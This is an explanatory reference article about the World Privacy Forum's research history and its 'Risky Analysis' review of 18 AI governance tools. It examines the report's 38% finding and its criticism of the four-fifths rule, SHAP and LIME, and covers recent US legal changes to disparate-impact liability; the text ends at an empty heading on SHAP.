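# The World Privacy Forum and "Risky Analysis", its review of AI governance tools

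## What is the World Privacy Forum, and what had it studied before AI governance tools?

The World Privacy Forum (WPF) is a small US nonprofit that researches how companies and governments collect, trade and use personal data. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) is its review of the questionnaires, frameworks, catalogues and software that governments and international bodies offer for assessing AI systems. It reported that 7 of 18 such tools mention, recommend or build in measures of fairness or explanation that researchers had criticised.

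Before it reviewed AI governance tools, WPF had spent twenty years studying other uses of data, mostly in health care, marketing and identity systems. Much of the reasoning in *Risky Analysis* comes from that work, as does WPF's reputation. Part of that reputation rests on claims about its influence that others have only partly confirmed.

### The organisation

Pam Dixon founded WPF in 2003 and still runs it as executive director. She was previously a research fellow at the Privacy Foundation, based at the University of Denver's law school. She has written nine books, and in 2021 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, gave her its Pioneer Award. Kate Kaye, the deputy director, joined in February 2023 after more than twenty years as a journalist covering data and technology for outlets such as Ad Age, Digiday and Protocol. She told Hendrix (2024), in *How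 To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that work on the review began around the end of April 2023, so it was one of her first projects at WPF. Robert Gellman, a privacy consultant since 1995, has written or edited many of WPF's reports and edited *Risky Analysis*.

WPF is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its tax return for 2024, which the nonprofit-data website Siviq reproduces, gives an address in Portland, Oregon, and lists two employees and a board of three, including Dixon. WPF took in $504,779 that year and spent $585,391, about three quarters of it on pay and benefits. It covered the gap from its reserves, which still stood at $1.8 million. It spent a little over $210,000 each on research and consumer education, and about $75,000 on policy work, such as testifying to Congress, but reported no lobbying.

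Contributions to the World Privacy Forum (WPF) rose from $153,033 in 2020 to $1.12 million in 2021, then fell to $1.01 million in 2022 and about $450,000 in each of the next two years. The public copy of its tax return withholds the donors' names. WPF's *About Us* page lists funding from the Rose Foundation's Consumer Privacy Rights Fund, the California Consumer Protection Foundation, individual donors, unnamed corporations and cy pres awards, which are sums from class-action settlements that a court directs to a related charity. WPF says it has policies that protect its independence, but neither document shows whether a company that makes AI or fairness software is among the donors. This matters more for WPF than for most charities of its size because Kaye and Dixon ask the publishers of AI governance tools to identify and prevent conflicts of interest.

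### Medical identity theft

The first of WPF's four main lines of research began with medical identity theft, a crime that the health system had barely counted. Dixon (2006), in *Medical Identity Theft*, defined it as the use of someone's name, and sometimes their insurance details, without their knowledge or consent, to get medical care or to bill falsely for care. She interviewed victims, police, prosecutors, insurers and hospital staff, read court cases, compared figures from fraud hotlines and surveys, and filed freedom-of-information requests.

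Some of the damage looks like ordinary identity theft. A Colorado man learned of the crime when a debt collector demanded $44,000 for surgery he had never had, and he was still clearing his name more than two years later. Dixon's main concern was the medical file. When an impostor receives treatment, the hospital records the impostor's diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in the victim's file, and the next doctor assumes they are the victim's. One woman in Florida said she had found her file altered, including her blood type. Dishonest doctors can also falsify records without an impostor. In a federal case in Massachusetts, a psychiatrist billed insurers for sessions that never took place, and to support the bills he recorded drug addiction and severe depression in the charts of people who were not his patients. One man discovered his false diagnosis after applying for a job.

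Such a file was harder to correct than a credit report. US credit law lets people dispute a false debt, but under HIPAA, the federal health privacy rule, patients had no right to make a hospital or insurer correct information that another provider had created. An error copied from one file to another could therefore remain where nobody had a duty to remove it. Dixon expected the planned national network of electronic health records to spread these errors faster and further. She recommended a right to delete fraudulent entries, one free copy of the record, a yearly list of all claims paid in a patient's name, and prompt notice to patients after a data breach.

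Dixon's estimate of the number of victims, a quarter to half a million people, is much weaker than her account of the harm. The low end of the possible range for 2003 was about 3,500, which she derived from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The high end was almost 3.25 million, a survey figure for a broad class of fraud that also included opening credit accounts and renting flats under a stolen name. Her own figure is a judgement within that range, whose ends differ by a factor of more than 900. She also did not make clear what period it covered, but in January 2008 California Healthline, in *Health Care Information Gets Wider Protection Under California Law*, reported her as saying that the crime had about 250,000 victims a year.

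WPF also says that it coined the term "medical identity theft" in the 2006 report. The phrase was already in use by the end of February 2006, about two months before the report came out. WPF may still have coined it earlier, since it had testified about the problem to a federal health-statistics committee in August 2005.

The clearest example of the report's influence is a California law that took effect at the start of 2008 and extended the state's breach-notification rules to medical and health-insurance data. California Healthline described the law as inspired in part by Dixon's report. SC Magazine's *California breach disclosure law covers medical records* made the same connection but gave Dixon herself as the source, so California Healthline may also have relied on her. The evidence of federal attention is firmer. In May 2008 the health department's technology office, ONC, awarded Booz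 Allen Hamilton a contract of about $450,000 to study medical identity theft. The resulting *Medical Identity Theft Environmental Scan* quotes WPF's definition, which covered only cases in which the victim did not consent, but also includes people who knowingly let someone else use their insurance, because the false entry ends up in the record either way. Dixon later spoke on a panel at the department's public meeting on the subject. WPF also credits the report with the federal law on medical breach notices and the removal of Social Security numbers from Medicare cards, but it cites no document for either claim.

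Eleven years after the first report, Dixon and Emerson (2017), in *The Geography of Medical Identity Theft*, tried to show where the crime was happening. Their main source was 6,939 complaints made between 2013 and 2017 to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance. They selected complaints about medical debts that the person denied owing, and mapped them as raw counts and per million residents. The raw counts mostly followed population. When mapped per million residents, a cluster of south-eastern states stood out, along with some scattered ones such as Nevada. The complainants also described a harm that WPF had only touched on before. Collectors pursued some victims for one to three years, and a debt that a victim had cleared from a credit report could reappear if the collector sold it and the buyer reported it as new.

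Dixon and Emerson warned against drawing sharp conclusions from self-reported data, and that warning applies to their own claim that the crime was growing. Fourteen states had no complaints in 2013, and a year later every state had some. That looks more like people discovering a complaint form than like the crime spreading that quickly. The search terms, which included "debt is not mine", would also have caught ordinary billing errors. The evidence about debt collection is stronger because it rests on hundreds of people's detailed accounts rather than on trends in the totals. Dixon and Emerson presented the study at an FTC workshop in December 2017, and the trade press covered it, including Becker's Hospital Review in *Medical identity theft affects different states at different rates*.

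### Data brokers

HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. It generally does not cover a marketing company that infers from other sources that someone is ill. Such companies are one kind of data broker, a business that gathers personal information from many places and resells it, usually without any contact with the people concerned.

On 18 December 2013, in *What Information Do Data Brokers Have on Consumers?*, Dixon (2013) gave the Senate Commerce Committee many examples of what brokers sold and asked for a law requiring them to let people opt out. Most of the attention went to her statement that a list of "rape sufferers" had recently been sold for 7.9 cents a name, which AdExchanger reported in *Sen. Jay Rockefeller Puts Acxiom, Epsilon and Experian on Notice*. She was referring to Medbase200, which supplied marketing lists to drug companies. It also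 advertised lists of domestic violence victims and of people with HIV or AIDS, according to the Slashdot contributor McGruber in *Data Broker Medbase200 Sold Lists of Rape & Domestic Violence Victims*.

The company disputed part of this. *Big Data Companies Are Selling Lists of Rape Victims to Marketing Firms*, a ThinkProgress article, reported that Medbase200 took the lists off its website after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. It also reported that a spokesperson for Medbase200's parent company said it had never meant to sell a list of rape victims and that the title came from a hypothetical list of health conditions. The record therefore supports saying that a broker advertised such a list at a price, but it is less certain whether anyone bought it or whether it contained real names. The advertisement was nearly enough for Dixon's argument, because she was disputing the industry's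 position that its own code of conduct protected vulnerable people.

Seven weeks later the committee's chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to six data brokers to ask about products that sorted people by financial vulnerability or health. In *WPF's data broker testimony results in new Congressional letters to data brokers*, a post on its own site, WPF called the letters a direct follow-up to what Dixon had revealed. The senator's press release traces the issue more generally to the hearing and to a report by the committee's own staff. The privacy blogger Dissent (2014) reproduced the release in *Rockefeller Presses Data Brokers for Details on Vulnerability-Based Marketing Tools* and thanked Dixon in a comment above it. Dixon probably gave the committee its most memorable example, but the investigation was already well under way when she testified. Rockefeller had opened it in October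 2012, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2013) in its notice of the hearing.

### Consumer scores

Brokers sell predictions about people as well as facts. Dixon and Gellman examined these predictions in *The Scoring of America*, published in April 2014. WPF had worked on the subject since 2007. A consumer score is a number, computed from personal data, that ranks or predicts something about a person. A familiar example is the credit score, which estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. Dixon and Gellman catalogued many others, including frailty scores for patients, "consumer prominence" scores that indicate purchasing power, and identity scores that estimate whether a person's claimed identity is genuine.

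Credit scores differ from other scores mostly in how the law treats them. According to Kaye and Dixon, lenders had used early credit models for about twenty years before regulation began in the 1970s. The scores were regulated because they helped decide whether people were eligible for something they needed. Under these laws, people can learn about automated decisions, dispute errors and seek redress, and the models are checked for accuracy and fit. Scores that companies use to choose whom to advertise to, or which patients to monitor, usually fall outside such laws, even if the arithmetic is much the same. The people being scored may never learn that these scores exist, so they wouldn't know to dispute errors in the data.

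The medical identity work gives this worry a practical basis. If a false diagnosis can stay in a hospital file for years, any score that draws on such data will carry the mistake in a form that is harder to recognise. Someone who sees only a numerical score can't notice the word "depression" and ask about it, as a reader of the file could.

People in government read *The Scoring of America*, though it is hard to show that it changed any rule. WPF says the White House cited its work in a review of big data, and Dixon testified to Congress on consumer scoring again in 2019. In 2023, WPF's Kaye and Dixon wrote that there had been no broader policy action on scores outside the credit laws, and that the use of such scores had become widespread and opaque as a result.

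WPF now presents *The Scoring of America* as an early study of machine learning, and *Risky Analysis* as its successor. Kaye more modestly told Hendrix that the older report was about earlier machine-learning processes and predictive analytics, which seems a fairer description. Both reports examine who checks a number before other people start to act on it, and that question connects them more than the technology does.

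### Aadhaar

The fourth body of work concerns Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which gives each resident a twelve-digit number tied to fingerprints and iris scans. WPF describes it as the largest biometric identity system in the world. Dixon did field research on Aadhaar in India between 2010 and 2014, while the government was enrolling much of the population, and published the results in 2017 as *A Failure to Do No Harm* in the Springer Nature journal *Health and Technology*.

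The article compares Aadhaar with the protections for biometric data in Europe and the United States and finds that India's system could not protect privacy to a similar degree. The "do no harm" in the title means that before a government enrols anyone, it should have data-protection rules, a body to enforce them and a remedy for people the system harms, because fingerprints, unlike passwords, cannot be replaced after a leak. India built the system first and still had no general data-protection law when the article appeared.

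The World Privacy Forum says that the Supreme Court of India cited this work twice in its 2018 Aadhaar decision, which is separate from the better-known August 2017 ruling that recognised privacy as a fundamental right. WPF does not say which of the 2018 opinions contains the citations. Four of the five judges upheld the system but limited its uses, including by ending the compulsory link to bank accounts and mobile phone numbers. The fifth, Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, dissented and would have struck down the whole Aadhaar Act. Citations in the majority opinion would connect Dixon's research to the limits India adopted, while citations in the dissent would show only that her argument had persuaded, or at least informed, Chandrachud. WPF accurately says that the court required Aadhaar to be curtailed and improved, but this does not establish that the article contributed to that outcome.

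### From consumer scores to AI governance tools

Of these four lines of research, Kaye and Dixon rely most on consumer scores to explain why they turned to AI governance tools. They compare the unregulated scores of 2014 to plumbing because the scores were a largely unseen part of many business processes and affected how companies treated people. They think governance tools are now in a similar position. The tools are spreading quickly, they often come with little documentation, and hardly any rules require publishers to show that the tools work.

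The publishers are often organizations that people trust by name. One is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency for measurement science and technical standards, which released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Another is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries that compares policies and agrees on common standards. The OECD keeps one of the largest online catalogues of AI governance tools, and both Kaye and Dixon belong to its network of AI experts.

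Consumer scores rank people, whereas governance tools assess AI systems, and many of the tools are guidance documents or lists of questions that produce no number, as Kaye and Dixon acknowledge. The comparison fits best when a tool returns a rating, such as how biased a model is. An official or a company can then read the rating as a fact about the model, although it depends on a formula that someone chose, perhaps for a different purpose. The experience with credit scores suggests that such a rating needs validation for the setting in which people rely on it. Some of the tools are already used where individuals have a lot to lose, including to assess AI systems that employers use in hiring.

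## How did "Risky Analysis" examine the tools, and what does its 38% figure mean?

Kaye and Dixon read what the publishers had released about each of the 18 tools and looked for any of three criticised measures. They flagged 7 tools, or 38.9%, which they give as "more than 38%". The figure is the share of tools whose official material mentions at least one of these measures. It does not show how often a tool gives a wrong answer, because Kaye and Dixon did not run the tools, and most of the seven only suggest a measure or name it as an example.

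### What counts as an AI governance tool

Kaye and Dixon define an AI governance tool as a "socio-technical" tool for mapping, measuring or managing AI systems and their risks in a way that puts principles of trustworthy AI into practice. "Socio-technical" means that the tools can include procedures that people follow as well as software. The principles are those of bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO, and include fairness, transparency and safety. Laws and regulations do not count as tools, although a law may require an agency to use one.

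A spreadsheet, a contract template and a software package can all meet this definition, so Kaye and Dixon sort the tools by what they contain: practical guidance, self-assessment questions, procedures with set steps, technical methods, code or software, and scores or classifications. They also include catalogues, which collect many tools in one place. Most tools combine several types.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a scored questionnaire. A federal agency that wants to automate a decision must answer questions about the system's purpose, design and data, and each answer carries points according to the risk it adds or reduces. The total determines the system's impact level, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as peer review or a human decision-maker. In a December 2022 report, Canada's immigration department assessed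 a system for sorting visitor record applications. It answered that the system would replace human decisions that require judgement, which added four points, and the total put the system at level 2, a moderate impact.

Chile's tool is practical guidance for public buyers. In December 2022 ChileCompra, the public procurement directorate, issued standard bidding terms for AI projects, which it piloted with the national health fund and the public criminal defender's office. An agency must consider statistical measures of equity when it chooses a model, and the agency, not the vendor, decides which measures suit the problem. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development has a procedure in which project managers need approval at three "gates" before they can put an algorithm into operation.

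Singapore's AI Verify is software that a company installs on its own systems, where it imports a model and runs the tests. The program takes the user through 11 sets of checks with 85 testable criteria. It calculates fairness measures for different groups of people, adds noise to the data to see whether the model still works, and produces a report. The OECD catalogue lists software, metrics and research papers, as well as links to auditing services that companies sell, but it does not assess AI systems itself. Developers and third parties submit the tools, and OECD staff vet the submissions for accuracy and objectivity and remove entries that go two years without an update.

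Only two of the 18 tools, AI Verify and another from Singapore, are classed as including code or software in *AI Governance Tools & Features Comparison*, World Privacy Forum's chart of the whole sample. Two of the 18 are catalogues, and six produce a score or a risk class. The rest consist mainly of guidance, questions and procedures.

### How they chose and read the tools

Some work on the review was done before April 2023. A footnote cites an interview from March 2023, and World Privacy Forum's *How AI Governance Tools Put Policy into Practice in Canada and Chile* dates the start to early 2023. The research ended on 31 October 2023, with a few minor updates afterwards. That day, Singapore released a catalogue of methods for evaluating generative AI, which became one of the 18 tools reviewed.

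"Risky Analysis" combined a literature review with a survey of tools. The review covered academic work from 2017 to 2023 on tools for fairness and explainability (the ability to show how a system reached an output), and it provided the three measures to look for in the survey. The survey covered more than 30 tools and related efforts from 13 national jurisdictions and several international bodies. Kaye and Dixon judged that 18 of these fully met their definition. They included others for geographical breadth, such as Masakhane, a Kenya-based foundation that builds datasets in African languages. They left out corporate tools and most of those from state and local governments, though the sample includes the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and the emirate of Dubai.

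"Risky Analysis" also names 14 people as sources, mostly academics. Several, including Elizabeth Kumar and Tim Miller, wrote the critical research on which the report relies, so the interviews help to explain the criticism but do not test it independently. None of the 14 comes from the OECD, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), India's NITI Aayog or the Singaporean agencies, whose tools the report faults. The seven faulted tools also include a toolkit from the Inter-American Development Bank's programme on responsible AI, but the programme's coordinator, Cristina Pombo Rivera, was both a source and one of four outside reviewers.

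Kaye and Dixon chose the 18 tools rather than sampling at random, and seven of the tools come from Singapore and the United States. They settled the wording of their definition on 10 November 2023, ten days after the research closed, so they did not select the tools by a rule fixed in advance. They say that other tools exist, and the field is certainly much larger. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) examined 435 tools for auditing AI. That is a different category from Kaye and Dixon's, so the comparison gives a sense of scale but not the share of tools they covered.

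### The seven tools

Appendix C of *Risky Analysis* explains the count. A tool counts if it "mentions, recommends or incorporates" at least one of three measures:

- the four-fifths rule, a 1978 US hiring guideline that treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact;
- SHAP, which divides a model's output among its input features using a method from game theory;
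- LIME, which explains a single output by fitting a simple model to randomly sampled points near that case.

Kaye and Dixon call these uses "off-label, unsuitable, or out-of-context". "Off-label" comes from medicine, where doctors sometimes prescribe a drug for a purpose its regulator has not approved.

| Publisher and tool | Measures that Kaye and Dixon list | How they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Chile (ChileCompra), bidding terms for AI | LIME | The terms suggest it as one way to explain outputs |
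| Inter-American Development Bank, data science toolkit | Shapley values (SHAP) | The handbook presents the method and gives it a detailed workbook section |
| India (NITI Aayog), principles for responsible AI | SHAP, LIME | The paper mentions both briefly |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore, fairness methodology | Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME | The guidance names two toolkits and the four-fifths rule; an earlier document offers SHAP or LIME, with a warning |
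| Singapore (Infocomm Media Development Authority), AI Verify | AI Fairness 360, SHAP | The software runs SHAP through a plugin; the 2022 pilot package also included AI Fairness 360 |
| US Government Accountability Office, AI accountability framework | AI Fairness 360 | The framework cites it as an example of guidance on ethical principles |
| OECD, catalogue of tools and metrics | Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, BlackBoxAuditing, SHAP, LIME and related methods | The catalogue hosts 15 entries that feature them |

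Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing are in the table because of the four-fifths rule. Only one of the 18 tools, the Monetary Authority's, appears to mention the rule directly. To find it elsewhere, Kaye and Dixon looked up the toolkit mentioned in the government document, then the research behind that toolkit.

Aequitas is an open-source bias checker from the University of Chicago. In their 2018 paper on it, Saleiro and colleagues suggest the 80% benchmark as a way to measure disparity. AI Fairness 360 is a collection of fairness methods that IBM built and donated to a Linux Foundation body in 2020. One of its algorithms, the Disparate Impact Remover, is designed to reduce disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral produces a markedly worse outcome for a protected group. The algorithm's documentation cites a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, who adopted a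 generalised form of the 80% rule. BlackBoxAuditing, which appears only in the OECD catalogue, takes its method for "repairing" data from the same paper.

This tracing is useful because an official who recommends AI Fairness 360 may not know that part of it is based on a US hiring guideline. But the connection gets weaker at each step. AI Fairness 360 contains several other algorithms, and an agency can recommend the toolkit without recommending the Disparate Impact Remover. The GAO is the only one of the seven counted solely because of the tracing. The other six mention or use SHAP or LIME, so without the tracing the result would be 6 of 18, or 33%.

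### What the 38% measures

The count gives a brief mention in a policy paper the same weight as working code. The following recount is this reference's own, not Kaye and Dixon's, and sorts the seven tools by how strongly they use a measure:

- One tool, AI Verify, builds a measure into software that it provides. That is 6% of the sample.
- One, the Inter-American Development Bank's toolkit, teaches readers how to apply a measure.
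- One, the OECD catalogue, distributes tools that other people made.
- Two, from Chile and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, offer the measures as options within broader guidance.
- Two, from India and the GAO, mention them in passing.

Even if the bank's toolkit and the OECD catalogue count as strong uses alongside AI Verify, the total is 3 of 18, or 17%. This recount is also flawed, because a measure's place in a document is a poor guide to its influence. A suggestion in Chile's bidding terms could steer many vendors towards LIME, while a plugin in free software may go unused.

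Some of the seven are also more cautious than their inclusion suggests. The earlier document from the Monetary Authority warns that explanation methods "may themselves introduce bias". Kaye and Dixon praise Chile's terms for requiring buyers to evaluate fairness metrics before relying on them, but still count the terms among the seven because they mention LIME.

The OECD catalogue has the opposite problem, because 15 of its entries are counted as one unit. The findings section of *Risky Analysis* gives the number of entries as "at least 12". The difference probably comes from the four-fifths rule. Nine entries involve SHAP or related methods and three involve LIME, which makes 12, and the three fairness toolkits bring the total to 15.

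The figure of 15 depends on the counting method. Kaye and Dixon count both of the list's entries for SHAP and both for LIME, but they count AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's InterpretML once each, although these also have two catalogue pages each. The list therefore covers 13 distinct items on 17 pages. Two of the items, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, estimate the value of training examples rather than explain a model's outputs, so much of the criticism of SHAP as an explanation method does not apply to them. Kaye and Dixon give no total for the catalogue, so nobody can calculate what share of it the 15 entries represent.

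With only 18 tools, each is worth more than five percentage points, so the choice of what to include matters a good deal. In their survey, Kaye and Dixon criticise the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques for including a case study of an Nvidia product that uses SHAP. They nevertheless leave the portfolio out of the 18, although it is a collection much like the OECD catalogue. Including it would make the result 8 of 19, or 42%. They also leave out UNESCO's ethical impact assessment and Japan's governance guidelines, and report none of the three measures in either. Adding only those two would give 7 of 20, or 35%. Adding all three would give 8 of 21, which is again 38%.

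The other 11 tools may also have faults, because Kaye and Dixon's 38% figure covers only three measures. None of the six tools that their chart classifies as producing a score or risk class is among the seven counted. The figure does not capture the risk of misleading scores, which is central to the comparison with consumer scores that led WPF to the subject.

Press coverage made the finding sound broader. *The well intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the researchers found "critical flaws" in more than a third of the tools, which it described as poor fit, weak vetting and missing documentation. Kaye and Dixon discuss all three problems, but the count did not measure vetting or documentation. They say checking for quality assessments was not a primary goal, and they noticed the uneven documentation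 along the way.

VentureBeat reported that 38% of the tools include "faulty fixes" and described the techniques as "problematic or ineffective". Its main example was the GAO's reference to AI Fairness 360, the most indirect of the seven cases. According to VentureBeat, Kaye also said that the four-fifths rule had appeared in private-sector tools in Singapore, India and elsewhere. That may be true of tools outside the sample, but Appendix C lists only SHAP and LIME for India. An accurate headline would have been that more than a third of a small, selected group of official tools refer to or use at least one measure that researchers dispute.

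### The tools in use

A tool's documents cannot show what officials do with it, so WPF has tried to find this out in later work. In *AI Governance on the Ground*, Kaye (2024) returned to Canada's questionnaire, which is not among the seven. She drew on conversations with Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, who oversee it at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, and with William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process.

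By August 2024, Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments, twice as many as Kaye and Dixon had found on the government's website in May 2023. Nearly half concerned immigration systems. Others covered a program that screens air cargo for explosives and other threats before loading, and one that supports decisions on veterans' disability benefits.

The secretariat sets the points for each answer by judging how much the question matters relative to the others, and it has adjusted them since the questionnaire became compulsory in 2019. It added questions about personal data and about data stripped of identifying details. In 2023 it began requiring agencies to examine how a system affects particular groups, using Gender-Based Analysis Plus, which also considers factors such as age, disability and ethnicity. These changes make the questionnaire more thorough, but scores from different years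 may not be comparable as a result.

The quality of an assessment depends heavily on who fills it in. IT departments often completed the early ones, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff with no background in law or human rights may be ill-equipped to do so. He and Hall thought the results improved when agencies brought in lawyers and specialists in the relevant field. Consulting the secretariat's team is optional, but Deshaies said it tends to produce a more robust assessment. Both officials run the process they were describing, and Kaye did not check their view by rescoring any system.

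Her account of the lawyers' experience gives some outside evidence that the assessments are useful. For Tao, they are the main public source of information about the systems that affect his clients. He and other lawyers had asked for the immigration department's gender-based analyses with little success before the department published one for a tool that sorts applications to an international youth work programme. The lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the system categorises applicants. This useful information came from a type of supporting document that the department rarely released, not from the assessment's score.

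WPF has also spoken to people who have used the tools in Chile. One of Kaye's articles, which Digital Government Hub summarises, looks at SUSESO, the country's social security regulator, as it automates medical claims processing. The agency has to balance cost-focused procurement criteria against ethical concerns about the system. Good guidance on fairness may have little effect if price dominates the purchase.

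*Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025), presented at a European workshop on algorithmic fairness, compares how people had put the Canadian, Chilean and Singaporean tools into practice. Kaye identifies possible improvements in how people apply and interpret the tools' metrics and in how agencies implement the tools, and considers users' interests and motives. She concludes that publishers should assess a tool adequately before releasing it, but that some shortcomings may emerge only when people use it in practice. A review of documents, including the one that produced the 38% figure, could miss such shortcomings.

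## Why does the report object to the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME?

Kaye and Dixon object to the four-fifths rule mainly because programmers have taken it from US hiring law and built it into general software. They object to SHAP and LIME because both can give misleading explanations of complex models, and people then trust those explanations. Numerical examples support most of these criticisms, but Kaye and Dixon overstate two of them.

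### The arithmetic of the four-fifths rule

The rule compares selection rates. A group's selection rate is the number of its members an employer selects, divided by the number who applied. To apply the rule, the employer divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate:

ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

If an employer hires 45% of the women who apply and 60% of the men, the ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. That is below 0.8, so it counts as evidence of adverse impact under the rule.

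The ratio doesn't account for how many people applied, so it can produce both false alarms and missed cases. Suppose an employer hires 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 5 of 10 from another. The ratio is 0.6, well below the threshold. But if the employer had chosen the eight at random, the groups would have differed by two or more hires about 65% of the time. Moving one job from the second group to the first would have made the ratio 1.

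Now suppose that 10,000 people from each group apply to a large employer, which hires 41% of one group and 50% of the other. The ratio is 0.82, so the employer passes. Yet the first group got 900 fewer jobs, and the gap is too large to be luck, since it is almost 13 times the standard error, the usual measure of how much such a difference varies by chance.

The 1978 guidelines allow for both problems. Under them, federal agencies "generally" apply the 80% threshold, but a smaller difference may also count as adverse impact and a larger one may not. In June 2023 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination, called the rule "a check" and warned employers not to rely on it alone. A program that applies only the 0.8 threshold omits these qualifications.

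The ratio is still useful as a first screen because it needs only four counts and anyone can repeat the calculation. It also measures the size of a gap, which a test of statistical significance does not. If an employer with 100,000 applicants from each group hired 50% of one and 49% of the other, the difference would be statistically significant, but the ratio would be 0.98, a gap too small to matter much in most settings. An auditor learns more from using both tests than from using either alone.

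### Fairness gerrymandering

Neither test helps if the auditor compares the wrong groups. Suppose that 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for jobs, and the employer hires all the Black men and white women and nobody else. Half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex get jobs, so the ratios for race and sex are both 1. The employer gets a perfect score on both, although it rejected every Black woman and every white man.

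Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering". Few real systems would produce such an extreme result, but software that adjusts a model until its ratios for race and sex look good can still produce a milder one.

Checking the combined groups as well exposes the problem here, but this becomes harder as the list of characteristics grows. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, and many will contain only a few people, so chance differences will again produce false alarms. Someone has to decide which combinations matter, and Kaye and Dixon report that software based on the rule may leave out this judgement, among others.

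### How a hiring guideline became code

In their 2015 paper, Feldman and colleagues extended the 80% threshold from hiring to any yes-or-no decision, then looked for the source of the disparity in the data. If a program can predict people's sex from other information, such as test scores, a model that uses those scores can treat men and women differently even if their sex isn't in its input data.

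They propose changing the scores. A woman and a man who hold the same rank within their own groups, such as the middle, get the same new score. This keeps the order within each group but removes the difference between the groups. IBM's Disparate Impact Remover performs this repair and lets the user choose how much of it to apply.

Feldman and colleagues used the 80% rule to define the problem, but the remover does not check whether any ratio reaches 0.8. Kaye therefore slightly overstated the connection when she told Hendrix that the algorithm is based on the rule. The repair may even be unlawful in employment, where the rule originated. Since 1991, federal law has barred US employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex.

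Using the rule outside US hiring is "off-label" because the threshold was only one part of a legal process. In a US lawsuit, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A fairness program that reports a ratio covers only part of the first step. It does not check whether the model measures anything relevant, or whether a better one is available.

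It is also less clear outside hiring what counts as being selected. Suppose a fraud detector flags 2% of one group and 1% of another. If the programmer compares the shares of people flagged, the ratio is 0.5 and the system fails, but if the programmer compares the shares not flagged, the ratio is 98 ÷ 99, or 0.99, and the same system passes. The guidelines don't settle which comparison to use because they were written for jobs, where selection is the good outcome.

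Even within hiring, software companies have relied on the rule. Kaye and Dixon cite a 2019 study of 18 vendors of automated job assessments, three of which explicitly mentioned the four-fifths rule. Several of the 18 said they tested their models for bias and fixed any they found.

### The rule's legal standing in the United States

The legal process around the rule is now in doubt too. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971, in a case against Duke Power, which required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. Congress later wrote such claims into Title VII, the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

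In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order directed the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026).

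The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. It argued that if employers can be liable for unequal results alone, they will make decisions by race to protect themselves. One of its examples is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city could keep the results and risk a lawsuit, or discard them because of the candidates' race.

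The opinion criticizes the guidelines for requiring an employer to prove, through a formal study, that a selection process is valid once the process shows an adverse impact. Depending on the type of study, the employer must document between 19 and 34 "essential" items. The Office of Legal Counsel would instead let an employer defend any practice that reasonably serves a valid business purpose. The opinion does not discuss the 80% threshold.

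Kaye and Dixon's sources worry about nearly the opposite problem, that people will use a passing ratio to excuse an unfair system. The two sides agree only that a ratio alone proves little.

The opinion does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring note that employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims also survive. But federal agencies have been withdrawing their support. The OPM, the government's personnel office, removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private employers. The FTC has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC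 Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The EEOC plans to rescind the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines in their own way. In June 2026, the White House's regulatory office separately extended its approval of the related record-keeping rules to 30 June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). The four-fifths rule remains in the EEOC's guidelines until a rescission takes effect, although the federal government has little interest in enforcing it.

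In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) defends the older approach. She chaired the EEOC when it issued its 2023 warning about relying on the rule alone. She argues that civil rights law sets the right test for any hiring software, which is whether it measures what the job requires, and that few other laws hold employers accountable for such systems.

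The dispute weakens one reason for using the 80% threshold in governance tools, because officials in other countries can no longer assume that US authorities support it. The ratio is still as useful for a first screen as it was before, since its arithmetic never depended on US law.

### How SHAP divides up an output

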